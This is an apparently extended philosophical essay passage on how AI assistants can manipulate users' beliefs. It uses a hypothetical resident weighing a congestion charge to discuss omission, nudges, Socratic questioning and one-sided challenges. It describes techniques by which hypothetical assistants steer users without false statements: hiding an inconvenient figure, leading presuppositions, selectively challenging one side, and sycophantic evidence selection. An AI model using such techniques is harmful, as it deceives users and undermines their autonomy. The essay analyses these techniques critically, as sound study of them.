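| Sincere thesis | The persuader believes the conclusion is true and justified | They have studied the evidence and believe it |
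| Misleading evidence | The persuader knows something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the conclusion | They know that takings fell by 6% |
| Deliberate suppression | The persuader leaves it out for fear that it will mislead the listener | They told C to omit the figure for this reason |
| Innocent expectations | The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission | Lena thinks C is an ordinary writing assistant |

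The designers are therefore rationally manipulating Lena through C, but small changes to the case would change this judgment. Breakey allows persuaders to lead with their most telling points and leave out the rest for lack of room. That excuse is weaker in a long conversation. Mentioning the figure only in small print, so that Lena misses it, would still count as suppression. If she already knew about the shops, she could bring them up herself, and C's silence would not plausibly be manipulation. If C carried the logo of a campaign for the charge, she would expect one-sided help, as she would from a salesperson.

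With a general-purpose assistant, the condition about expectations is the hardest to judge. Breakey gives the example of a best friend who sells cars. You might assume that the friendship comes before the job and that your friend will tell you anything that matters to your decision. Lena could make the same assumption about an assistant that a company presents as her helper. She may have heard that AI systems can be biased, but that is hardly a compelling reason to expect C to hide a figure that would strengthen her letter.

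### Why it might wrong Lena

Breakey has three objections to rational manipulation, all based on autonomy, and they apply even if the designers are right about both the charge and the department store. The objection from consent is that Lena accepted C's help on the understanding that it would tell her what she would want to know, and C takes advantage of that understanding, because its case is more convincing if she thinks it is complete. Breakey says that rational manipulation therefore fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the other person understands and consents to it. If C told Lena that it was holding back a fact because she might draw the wrong conclusion, she would presumably ask to see it.

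Another objection concerns epistemic autonomy. The designers could have given Lena both the figure and their explanation, and let her judge whether the department store accounted for the fall. Instead, they assumed she would get it wrong and made that judgment for her. Her new belief is also fragile, because she will have no answer if a neighbour mentions the shops next week. She may then stop trusting C on other subjects. Breakey borrows a distinction from David Godden: an intervention can improve a person's epistemic situation, by giving her a true belief, while weakening her epistemic agency. Goldman's standard takes only the improvement in her situation into account.

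The objection from personal autonomy would hold even if C reasoned far better than Lena. In Breakey's view, superior reasoning doesn't entitle anyone to govern another person's thoughts, because each person's reason is for running their own life. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that paternalism doesn't violate autonomy where people value something only as a means, and that people value beliefs this way in the cases he has in mind, such as drug testing and jury trials. Breakey answers that this depends on what the person herself values. Lena probably doesn't care whether she works out the bus timetable for herself, but she may care a great deal about reaching her own view on how her town should change.

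Stephen John, whose work Breakey discusses, defends something close to what C does. John argues that most people have an idealised picture of science, so they lose confidence in sound findings when they see how scientists really work, as happened in the "climategate" controversy over climate research. He concludes that experts may do better to hide some of how they work. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. John concedes that hiding evidence can reinforce the mistaken picture that made hiding it seem necessary. Breakey accepts that a rare, urgent emergency might justify rational manipulation, and that teachers may select what young children hear, but he doesn't think good consequences are enough justification in ordinary life.

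Ahlstrom-Vij's premise that people overrate their reasoning also weakens his own argument, because it applies to the people who decide what others should not hear. C's designers might be wrong about the department store, and because they have hidden the figure, no resident can tell them so.

The sunlight test has limits. It doesn't rule out open pressure such as nagging, and it has to be applied to a practice rather than to each use of it. An assistant that occasionally plants an error to keep its users alert would spoil the exercise by pointing out the error in advance, but it can tell users that it does this and ask whether they want it to.

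With that adjustment, the test suggests a working definition. A belief change is legitimate when someone makes it by weighing considerations that bear on the question, through a process they would accept if they understood it. C fails the second part. But the standard can't depend only on what people would accept. Breakey describes a listener who can't tell science from pseudoscience and resents a scientist for never discussing the theories the listener finds relevant. The listener would reject the process, yet the scientist isn't manipulating him. The definition therefore has to require a process that a person could reasonably accept, though people can still disagree about what is reasonable.

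### Nudges and boosts

Friction usually changes the setting in which people decide, as nudges do, and rarely hides facts. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, define a nudge as a feature of the setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy to avoid. Standard examples are enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out and putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. A delay would be a nudge if Lena could skip it with one click, but it might not be if she couldn't skip it.

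Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with "boosts", which build a person's competence to make their own choices. Automatic pension enrollment is a nudge that relies on people's tendency to do nothing, and it works whether or not they learn anything about saving. One boost they describe is a computer tutorial that taught people to turn probabilities into counts, such as 3 people in 200 instead of 1.5%, which makes it easier to reason about things like medical tests. The skill showed no decline after 15 weeks. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it has to be open about its purpose, and people who don't share that purpose can decline. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, especially nudges that don't engage people's deliberation.

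They also propose telling the two apart by removing the intervention and seeing whether the change in behaviour lasts. If behaviour reverts, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the change lasts, it was more likely a boost, although a nudge repeated often enough can also leave a lasting habit. For Assistant A, this would mean checking whether Lena, writing her next letter without help, asks herself what would change her mind.

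The check has to measure Lena's skill at judging proposals, because a lasting belief is little evidence of it. She might keep supporting the charge for years because C hid the shop figure from her, and still be no better at thinking about the next proposal.

Boosts may not always be morally better. *The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025) discusses a chart about breast cancer screening that follows 200 women. Without screening, four die of the disease. With screening, three die, but three others are treated unnecessarily. Of the twelve women who survive after screening finds their cancer, eleven would have survived anyway. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the chart, although its leaflet gives the one life saved and the three unnecessary treatments in words. Bovens wonders whether the service feared that the chart would put women off screening. He suggests that health officials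 might sometimes choose to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

This is a much harder case than C, because lives depend on it. Breakey would probably accept a leaflet that puts some facts ahead of others, but not one that omits the eleven survivors for fear of how women would respond. His exception for emergencies wouldn't apply, since routine screening is neither rare nor urgent. Bovens's reasoning is also easy to extend. C's designers could argue that cleaner air saves lives too, and most people with a cause could make a similar claim.

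### Whether unavoidable influence excuses deliberate influence

A designer might reply that nobody can present a choice neutrally. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because any choice has a setting and the setting has effects. Sunstein (2024) observes that every shop displays some products first, every menu lists its dishes in some order, and every website has a design. Likewise, an assistant that gives Lena four facts about the charge has to put one of them first.

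The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job near the door and bumps him off the train just before it leaves. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train. Similarly, some fact has to come first in Lena's list, but the designers don't have to choose the one most likely to win her over. They could order the facts randomly or start with whatever she asked about. C's omission is even harder to excuse, because there was room for another sentence.

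Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that deliberate design is unavoidable. Many old cities grew gradually without a planner, and saying that "urban planning is inevitable" because every city has a layout would stretch the meaning of "planning". He adds that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that are both systematic and large, so many choices come out much the same regardless of wording. This is less reassuring for a long conversation, in which an assistant also selects facts and objections.

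Sunstein's conclusion is narrower than the designer needs anyway. He defends nudging in general but accepts objections to particular nudges. In a passage from his 2016 book that Koralus quotes, he says that some nudges have illicit ends, and that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation. The inevitability of influence therefore shows only that influencing the user isn't enough to justify a complaint, and it can't show that C's choices are acceptable.

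Koralus is more worried about scale. When a friend gives Lena a slanted account, she can check it with other people who have heard something different. If most of the town uses C, hardly anyone she asks will know about the shops. He argues that AI nudging could in this way damage the process by which many people who learn separately correct one another's mistakes. A well-meaning designer with many users needs to be much surer of being right than a well-meaning friend does.

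### What advance consent covers

C's designers could give up secrecy and ask for permission. Suppose they offer a mode called "Challenge me" and Lena turns it on. She has agreed to awkward questions, objections, and the chance that she will change her mind, but not to let someone else decide in advance which way it should change. Similarly, a chess player who hires a coach to attack her openings accepts that she will lose some games, but she hasn't agreed to be talked into giving up chess.

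People can also consent to being moved toward a given conclusion. Bovens points out that he can authorize his spouse to nudge him into eating better and still be acting autonomously, because the nudges serve a goal he has already chosen. Lena would do something similar if she asked C for the best case in favour of the charge. She would know she was getting one side and could look elsewhere for the other.

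What she agrees to is less clear if she says, "Convince me of whatever you think is right." This lets C choose the conclusion and probably decide which points matter most, but it doesn't obviously let C hide a figure she would want to see. Breakey considers pupils who trust a teacher to decide what to leave out, and finds their consent unclear too, since they may resent the omissions when they grow up.

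People can consent to an omission without knowing what is left out, as jurors do. Jurors know that the court excludes certain kinds of evidence, and why, but not what it has excluded in their case. C could likewise tell users that it leaves out figures people often misread but will show them on request. This offer matters because lawyers for both sides can argue about what a jury should hear, while nobody argues on Lena's behalf about what C should tell her.

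If the designers never asked Lena, they might appeal to what she would have said. Pritchard mentions one version of this idea, that a paternalistic measure might be acceptable if the person would have agreed to it had she been consulted, known the relevant facts, and been fully rational. This fits C badly, because a fully rational Lena wouldn't misread the shop figure and so would have no reason to want it hidden. The designers would have to ask what she would want for herself given her actual tendency to misread figures. She might well want the figure and the explanation together.

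Approval after the fact is weak evidence too. Godden suggests that an intervention should leave people able to understand and endorse it later. This condition is demanding if Lena has to learn about the missing figure before deciding whether she endorses the intervention. If she only has to say she is happy with her new opinion, successful manipulation would often meet it.

Even explicit consent can be invalid or too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, manipulation is commonly thought to undermine the validity of consent, so the designers can't fix the problem by manipulating Lena into turning on "Challenge me". Her permission also covers only what C does to her, so she can't consent on behalf of a council that the letters mislead.

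## When Socratic questions help people think and when they lead them

An assistant with a "Challenge me" mode could state its objections, but many designers would rather have it ask questions, hoping that users will reach their own conclusions. Their model is usually Socrates, who questions people in two different ways in Plato's dialogues. Often he refutes them by drawing out beliefs of theirs that contradict each other, which leaves them with a problem to solve. In the *Meno*, he also uses questions to bring a boy who has never studied geometry to a correct theorem. This looks much more like steering, because Socrates had the answer in mind from the start.

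### Drawing out a contradiction

Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, describes the usual pattern of refutation, which scholars call the elenchus. Socrates asks a question and gets an answer, *p*, then asks more questions and gets the answers *q*, *r* and *s*. He then shows that *q*, *r* and *s* together imply that *p* is false, so the person answering can't consistently believe all four.

Meno, a young aristocrat, goes through this several times while trying to define virtue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* recounts that he once suggests virtue is the ability to rule over others. But he also agrees that children and slaves can have virtue, and that ruling unjustly isn't virtuous, so he has to give up at least one of these claims.

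An assistant could do the same with Lena. Suppose she says it is unfair to charge people for driving into the centre (*p*). The assistant asks whether the town is right to charge for parking there, and she says yes, because spaces are scarce (*q*). She agrees that road space is also scarce at busy hours (*r*), and that scarcity is an equally good reason for both charges (*s*). Her answers contradict *p*. She could decide that the congestion charge is fair after all. But she could also decide that parking charges are unfair too, or take back *s* on the grounds that a nurse on an early shift can choose where to park but not whether to drive.

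The contradiction doesn't settle which of these she should do. If the assistant asks, "So the charge is fair after all?", it is pushing her toward one of several ways to resolve it. Socrates often does this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* notes that he tends to treat the original claim as the false one, which doesn't follow logically. Benson argues that Socrates has no basis for doing so, because he requires only that the speaker believe *q*, *r* and *s*, and the speaker also believed *p*. Gregory Vlastos held that Socrates has grounds for keeping those of his own beliefs that have survived many such tests, an answer the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* finds persuasive. That might justify someone who has argued with many different people for decades, but it doesn't help Lena after one conversation.

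The questioner also chooses which beliefs to bring up. A supporter of the charge who thinks public services should be free to use can be refuted just as easily as Lena. Most people probably hold some conflicting beliefs, so an assistant that looked for contradictions on only one side would find plenty.

Refutation usually fails to persuade people in Plato's dialogues, though. By Benson's count, Socrates examines 21 people with some claim to wisdom, finds it in none of them, and convinces only seven of their ignorance. Others change the definition, give way to another speaker or leave angrily. Of the seven, only Meno and the boy continue the discussion after admitting that they don't know. All of them are literary characters, but their reactions give designers a reason to doubt that users will welcome refutation.

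### Doubling the square

In Plato's *Extract from Meno Dialogue*, Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has never learned geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

1. The boy says the sides would be twice as long, so four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it contains four of the original squares. Its area is 16, and they wanted 8.
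2. The boy tries three feet. Three times three is nine, so that is wrong too.
3. The boy says he doesn't know. Socrates tells Meno that the boy is better off, because he now has a reason to look for the answer, whereas before he would have gone on confidently repeating his mistake.
4. Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a large one, and draws a line from corner to corner across each. The four lines enclose a tilted square. Each line cuts a small square in half, so the tilted square consists of four halves of two square feet each, which makes eight. The boy points to the diagonal as the side they were looking for.

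In modern terms, the diagonal of the original square is √(2² + 2²) = √8, or about 2.83 feet. No whole number or fraction equals √8, so the boy could have kept guessing lengths forever without getting it right.

### Whether the questions carry the answer

Socrates insists that he is only asking questions, not teaching. Readers have long objected that the questions contain the answer. Socrates draws the diagonal himself, then asks whether it doesn't cut each square in half. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the boy replies 18 times in this last stage. He simply agrees in 11 replies, says "I do not understand" in one, and supplies a number or points to a line in only six.

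Scholars mostly accept that Socrates leads the boy, but dispute what follows from it. The Internet Encyclopedia's article says that Socrates clearly asks leading questions and even shows the boy the answer in the form of a question, but still helps him work out the reasoning. Ebrey, in *The Meno*, agrees that Socrates designed the questions to guide the boy, but argues that the boy judges each step for himself and doesn't take it on Socrates' authority. Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, replies that two people who didn't know the solution could have had a similar conversation, or one person could have thought it through alone. This is a good reply to the charge that the boy relied on an authority, but one of those two people would still have had to think of the diagonal, which the boy didn't do.

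The boy's agreement doesn't show much by itself, either. Early in the lesson, Socrates asks whether four lines of four feet will enclose eight square feet, then draws the figure and asks whether it has an area of eight square feet. The boy wrongly says yes both times, and finds out only when he counts the squares inside. If Socrates had tried to lead him to a false theorem, the boy could have caught the mistake in the same way.

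Ebrey's defence therefore works well for geometry, where a learner can check each step, but it is weaker for a congestion charge. Lena can check some facts, such as the daily fee, but she can't determine by counting whether the charge is fair. If a questioner leads her to a wrong conclusion, she will have nothing like the nine square feet to show her the mistake.

Even in geometry, someone can reach the right answer without understanding it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that the slave boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that the boy would need to be asked the same questions many times in different forms before he really knew. Vlastos (1965) stresses in *Anamnesis in the Meno* that the boy ends with a true belief, not knowledge.

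Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, tested this on teenagers at a science camp in Patagonia. They turned the dialogue into a 40-minute lesson of 23 questions, which a class of 41 answered in writing. The teenagers made mistakes at the same two points as the boy. By the end, 78% of them could answer the last question, which is where Socrates stopped testing the boy. But only 57% of those who answered it could then double a new square on their own, which is fewer than half of the original class. In a comparison group of 40 who had no lesson, nobody could.

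Those who doubled the fresh square had learned something useful. They solved 63% of a further set of problems involving diagonals, such as drawing a square with half the area. Those who couldn't double it solved 17%, hardly better than the comparison group's 11%. An earlier study by the same researchers, *From ancient Greece to modern education* (Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, 2011), similarly found that almost half the participants followed every question and then failed with a square of a different size. The camp experiment didn't test a plain explanation, which might have worked no better. Still, a designer can't conclude from a user's final "yes" that the questions taught the user anything.

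### Changing your mind by your own lights

Koralus, who worries about large-scale nudging by AI, would like AI systems to work more like good philosophy tutors. He argues that taking a question seriously can change your judgment by your own standards, and that the new judgment is yours wherever the question came from.

His example is a kind of puzzle named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Suppose you think knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have good reason to believe it. Your watch shows noon, so you believe it is noon. It is noon, but the watch is broken and shows the right time by luck. Did you know it was noon? Most people say no, even though the belief was true and justified, so they tend to change their minds about the definition.

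The question describes a case, their own verdict on the case conflicts with the definition, and they decide which to keep. Nobody has told them that the definition is wrong, and they could have thought of the broken watch themselves and reasoned the same way. The question also reveals less than Socrates' question about the diagonal, since it doesn't contain a better definition.

Koralus uses the idea of erotetic equilibrium to explain what makes such questions good ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium if it would survive an appropriate range of further questions. Lena's opposition to the charge is in equilibrium if she would keep it after considering bus times, air quality, shop takings and who could avoid paying. She doesn't need to have considered them all, because Koralus thinks that trying to ask every question leads to scepticism and paralysis.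 It is enough that people respond to questions when they come up. On his view, an outside question preserves your autonomy if it helps you reach judgments that are in erotetic equilibrium.

Koralus accepts that phrasing something as a question doesn't guarantee that it helps people think. Suppose you are in a hurry and about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which is also what you would choose after careful thought. The delivery app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" You worry about missing out and order something else. The app only asked a question and pointed to some information, but it moved you away from the choice you would have made on reflection. As Koralus puts it, "The sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", where a sophist is someone who argues to win and doesn't care about the truth.

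For Koralus, the difference is the questioner's aim. The philosopher is trying to help you reach equilibrium, and must seek the truth to do so. This is a reasonable definition, but Lena can't observe an assistant's aims, and two assistants with different aims could ask her the same question. She may not know an assistant's opinions either, since Pradhan and colleagues found that models often don't disclose them.

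### Who decides which questions count

A judgment can survive one range of questions and fail another, so it matters a lot who decides which range is appropriate. Koralus says we can never fully settle which range that is, because settling it would take another inquiry, and we would have to choose the questions for that one too. He does rule out some questions. Scientists needn't prove that no evil demon is deceiving them before they trust an experiment, and people enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there are lovelier friends at another table.

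In other cases, he relies on truth-seeking communities. Over time, they develop a shared sense of which questions matter, and he calls a structured set of such questions an "inquiry complex". He wants people to control their own AI systems and choose which communities' questions to use, and he wants a marketplace that keeps these sets in competition.

This should work best where people who disagree about the answers agree about the questions. Koralus observes that philosophers often do, but people in Lena's town may not. Transport planners would want her to consider how long buses spend in queues, how many car journeys people could avoid, and what the revenue would pay for. Shopkeepers would want her to consider where else customers might go, how deliveries would work, and what happens to the high street if takings fall. She might give up her opposition after considering the planners' questions,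 but could easily keep it after considering the shopkeepers'. Both sets of questions are sensible, and much of the dispute about the charge is over which matters more.

If the assistant's maker picks the list, the maker can steer the user. Assistant C hid the fall in shop takings, but it could have protected Lena's support for the charge almost as well by never mentioning shops. Her view would then have been stable only because a question that might have weakened it was missing. If Lena picks the list, she may choose one from people who think as she does and become too confident in her opinion. Combining every list would produce more questions than anyone would answer.

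Koralus says that a good tutor's view of the subject guides which questions the student explores, and that a novice often can't tell what that view is. He considers this acceptable because the student remains free to answer differently, and may end up in equilibrium while disagreeing with the tutor. But philosophy students usually have other tutors and a library. Someone who discusses the charge only with an assistant gets one selection of questions and may not realise that others were left out.

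A partial remedy would be to ask people on each side which questions they think their opponents need to answer, and to let Lena see both lists. The assistant would still decide where to start and when to stop. But it would no longer decide alone which doubts are relevant, and she could notice if it skipped any of the questions.

### Conclusions people reach for themselves

Koralus treats a conclusion as yours if the questioning helped you think. But a conclusion can also feel like yours because of what psychologists call self-persuasion, in which someone puts you in a situation where you come up with the arguments yourself, without trying to convince you directly. The usual claim is that people hold the resulting views more firmly, and for longer, than views they have only heard someone else argue for.

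In one experiment, researchers asked people whether college should give a general education or prepare students for careers. They then led them to expect that they would write an essay for one side, and had them judge arguments from both. People who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the rest. Those who expected to argue against their own view accepted nearly equal numbers from each side. The side they were assigned also influenced their final opinions, although nobody had written an essay.

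So the same instruction made people more even-handed and moved them in a direction the researchers had chosen. An assistant that asks Lena to make the best case for the charge might also do both. Psychologists have suggested several explanations for such effects, including that we trust arguments more when we think of them ourselves, or that we come up with the ones that suit us best. If either is right, a question could steer Lena more strongly than an assertion, because she is less likely to argue with her own answer than with someone else's claim.

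Evidence from AI systems gives some reason to doubt that people need to voice a conclusion themselves to change their minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue against conspiracy theories with people who believed them, and removed possible causes of the drop in belief one at a time. Belief still fell when a single tailored message replaced the conversation, and when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The drop shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without using facts or arguments.

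However, Costello and colleagues had no condition in which the AI only asked questions, so their results can't show whether questions would have worked better or worse. Many conspiracy theories also conflict with plain facts, whereas Lena's view of the charge depends partly on what she thinks is fair. In disputes like hers, questions could plausibly steer people more effectively than assertions do, but the research on self-persuasion mostly concerns tasks such as role-playing, which differ from a conversation with an assistant.

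We can be more confident that users' feeling of ownership doesn't show that the questioning was fair. Chen and Gero's Socratic chatbot gave users that feeling, but a chatbot that asked one-sided questions might well do the same.

### Three questions for Lena

Suppose that Lena still opposes the charge, and that an assistant asks her one of these:

- "What do you think would happen in the town centre if the charge went ahead?"
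- "What should the council do with the spare road space once the charge has cut traffic?"
- "How would quieter streets affect the people who live in the centre?"

The question about what would happen is open. Lena can answer that the shops would close, that the air would improve, or that nothing much would change. Like any question, it directs her attention, in this case to consequences and away from fairness, but it doesn't favour an answer. If she changes her mind after thinking about it, it will be for reasons she found herself and could probably explain to a neighbour.

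The question about road space presupposes that the charge will cut traffic. Whether she suggests wider pavements or a cycle lane, she has accepted that claim without seeing evidence. She could reply that she doesn't expect traffic to fall, but she would first have to notice the assumption and then refuse to answer the question as asked. If self-persuasion works as psychologists think, planning the new pavements may also make her like the charge more. Socrates' question about the diagonal is leading too, but it states its claim openly, so the boy can check it and say no. The assistant could be as open by asking whether she thinks traffic would fall and offering figures from towns that have tried a charge.

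Being true doesn't by itself justify the presupposition. Traffic may well fall, but then the assistant has good evidence to show her and doesn't need to get her to accept the claim without noticing it.

The question about quieter streets is fair on its own. But suppose the assistant has already asked how long buses spend in queues and how traffic affects children walking to school, and never asks who would have to pay. Lena can answer each question honestly and check most of her answers. By the end, she has described three benefits of the charge in her own words and hasn't thought about a single cost. If she now supports it, the question "Who would have to pay and couldn't avoid it?" may change her mind, so her view isn't in erotetic equilibrium. She won't discover this unless someone asks her that question. Rewording the question about quieter streets wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong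 with it. A reviewer would have to read the whole series of questions and compare it with the series a supporter gets.

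## How one-sided challenges steer people without a false word

A long series of questions gives a questioner many chances to favour one side, but a single fair challenge is enough to do so if only the other side receives it. Selective friction is friction that falls more on one side of a question than on the other, such as Assistant B's question to opponents of the congestion charge. A small invented model shows how large the effect can be.

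### Looking again

Suppose people in Lena's town disagree about whether the charge would cut traffic by a fifth, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each person looks at one piece of evidence, such as a report from a town that already has a charge, and answers yes or no. Their answer is right 70% of the time. An assistant then says "look again" only to the people who answered no. They read a different report, which is also right 70% of the time, and adopt whatever answer it supports.

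If the true answer is yes, 70 of every 100 people say yes at first. The other 30 look again and 21 switch, so 91 end up saying yes. If the true answer is no, 30 people wrongly say yes at first. The other 70 look again and 21 switch, so 51 end up saying yes.

| Who looks again | Say yes when yes is true | Say yes when no is true | Say yes overall | Answer correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
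| Nobody | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Only those who said no | 91% | 51% | 71% | 70% |
| Everyone | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The one-sided challenge raises the share of yes answers by 21 percentage points, whether the correct answer is yes or no. The change is therefore entirely directional pull (movement toward one side regardless of the truth), with no truth-tracking gain (movement toward whichever side is true). Yet the assistant has said nothing false, and "look again" is sensible advice for anyone who has read only one report. Checking users' overall accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem, because the challenge corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

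If the assistant challenges everyone, the share of yes answers stays at 50%. Accuracy doesn't improve, because people in this model discard their first look instead of combining it with the second. One-sided challenges do more damage when the assistant persists. If it sends everyone who still says no to a third report, the overall share of yes answers rises to 81.5% and accuracy falls to 65.8%.

Real people often stick to their first answer, and two reports may share the same mistake. Both would make the effect smaller but not reverse it, because only people who first said no ever switch.

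Something similar happened in physics. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. As the physicist Richard Feynman told the story, later researchers who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, and found one. They looked less hard when their number was close to his. The accepted value rose to the right one in small steps, although nobody had to fake a measurement.

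### When users weigh the evidence perfectly

Users who ignore their first look are easy to steer. An ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would combine both looks. Her credence in yes, her degree of belief from 0 to 1, starts at 0.50. Each report supporting yes multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, and each report supporting no multiplies them by 3/7.

If her first report supports yes, her credence rises to 0.70 and the assistant leaves her alone. If it supports no, her credence falls to 0.30 and the assistant tells her to look again. A second report that supports yes cancels the first and returns her to 0.50. A second report that supports no lowers the odds of yes to 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, a credence of 9/58, or about 0.155.

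| What she reads | Probability | Final credence in yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A report for yes, then nothing more | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A report for no, then one for yes | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two reports for no | 0.29 | about 0.155 |

The average credence is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.21 × 0.50 + 0.29 × 0.155 = 0.50, the same as at the start. But without the assistant, half of users would have leaned toward no. Now only 29% do, and the other 21% are undecided. If only people who lean toward no write to the council against the charge, the council gets 42% fewer opposing letters.

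None of these users is worse informed than before. Those who end at 0.155 have better grounds for saying no, and those at 0.50 have learned that the evidence is mixed. The assistant skews the result by never testing the people who said yes. If it had sent them to a second report too, 42% would have dropped to 0.50.

Telling users about the assistant's rule wouldn't remove the effect by itself. The request to look again depends only on what the first report showed, which the user already knows, so it gives her no new information about the charge. This is awkward for accounts that define manipulation by secrecy, because B's effect on ideal reasoners doesn't depend on secrecy. Disclosure would still be useful, since a supporter who knew the rule could find a second report herself.

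### A prosecutor and a judge

Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can gain by choosing what a perfectly rational person learns, even if that person knows what the persuader is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must report the full result.

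The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then knows that half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict all 60. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent.

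The judge's average credence in guilt is still 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.30. On the standard Bayesian view it must be, because anyone who expects new evidence to make them more confident should already be more confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality puts no other limit on the beliefs a persuader can produce. The prosecutor gains because the judge can only convict or acquit, however confident she is. Making her certain of innocence in 40 cases does not hurt his conviction rate, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

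Residents also face a yes-or-no choice about whether to write to the council. B makes some opponents surer of their view, but they would have written anyway, while others lose enough confidence that they don't write. If the council instead asked residents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and averaged the answers, B would gain nothing if the residents were ideal Bayesians.

The prosecutor designs his whole investigation in advance, whereas B only decides who keeps looking and who stops. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) studies that narrower power, using the example of a committee chair who can't hide or invent anything but can choose when to end the discussion and call a vote. Suppose the members start out 50% sure that the chair's favourite option is right, and will vote for it once they are two-thirds sure. A chair who stops the discussion as soon as they reach that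 point, and otherwise lets it run, will get his way in half the cases where his option is wrong.

In a USC news release about the published study, Brocas advises giving people enough information to reach a certain confidence, "but stop once you reach that level". The release gives the example of a drug company that publishes every study it does. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may run no follow-up trials.

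The chair has less influence if members can easily find things out for themselves, and none if doing so takes no effort. B's influence over Lena's town would similarly depend on how much effort it takes to look elsewhere. This is concerning because many people use an assistant to save themselves that effort.

There is also a dispute about whether average belief has to stay the same. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that it doesn't when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. Suppose you have a few seconds to decide whether a string with missing letters can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you can be certain. If you don't, you can't tell whether there is no word or you missed it, so your confidence should fall only a little. On average, then, searching makes people more confident that there is a word.

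Dorst tested this by tossing coins. One group got a solvable string if a coin landed heads, and another group if it landed tails. The first group's average confidence in heads ended up at 57.7% and the second's at 36.3%. The gap was much smaller when people saw marbles drawn from urns, which are easier to interpret. Looking for a flaw in your own opinion is more like looking for a word than seeing a marble. If Dorst is right, asking only opponents to search for flaws would reduce both their average opposition to the charge and the number of letters they send. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a forum reply, defends the standard view that a rational person can't expect her beliefs to move in a particular direction. But that dispute is about what is rational, and people's beliefs moved in Dorst's experiment whether or not it was rational.

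### Evidence chosen to please the user

A sycophantic assistant also selects evidence, but in favour of whatever the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out how this affects a Bayesian who assumes the evidence is impartial. The user states a hypothesis, and the assistant supplies examples that one would expect to see if it were true. The user then treats these examples as independent evidence about the world.

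Their proof assumes that people state a hypothesis in proportion to how likely they think it is. To illustrate this with the 70% model, take 100 users with a credence of 0.70 in yes, so that 70 of them tell the assistant "yes" and 30 tell it "no". The assistant gives each user a report that has a 70% chance of supporting what they said. On average, 58 users get a report supporting yes and their credence rises to about 0.845, while 42 get a report supporting no and theirs falls to 0.50. The average credence stays at 0.70 whether the true answer is yes or no, because the truth doesn't affect which reports users get. Impartial reports would have moved the average to about 0.74 if yes was true and 0.60 if it was false.

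A user who keeps receiving evidence tailored to the same hypothesis grows steadily more confident in it. So individual users can become more confident while the group gets no closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers. If someone guessed "goes up by two", one version of the chatbot would offer a set that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and another would offer one that didn't, such as 2, 8, 14.

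| How the chatbot chose numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

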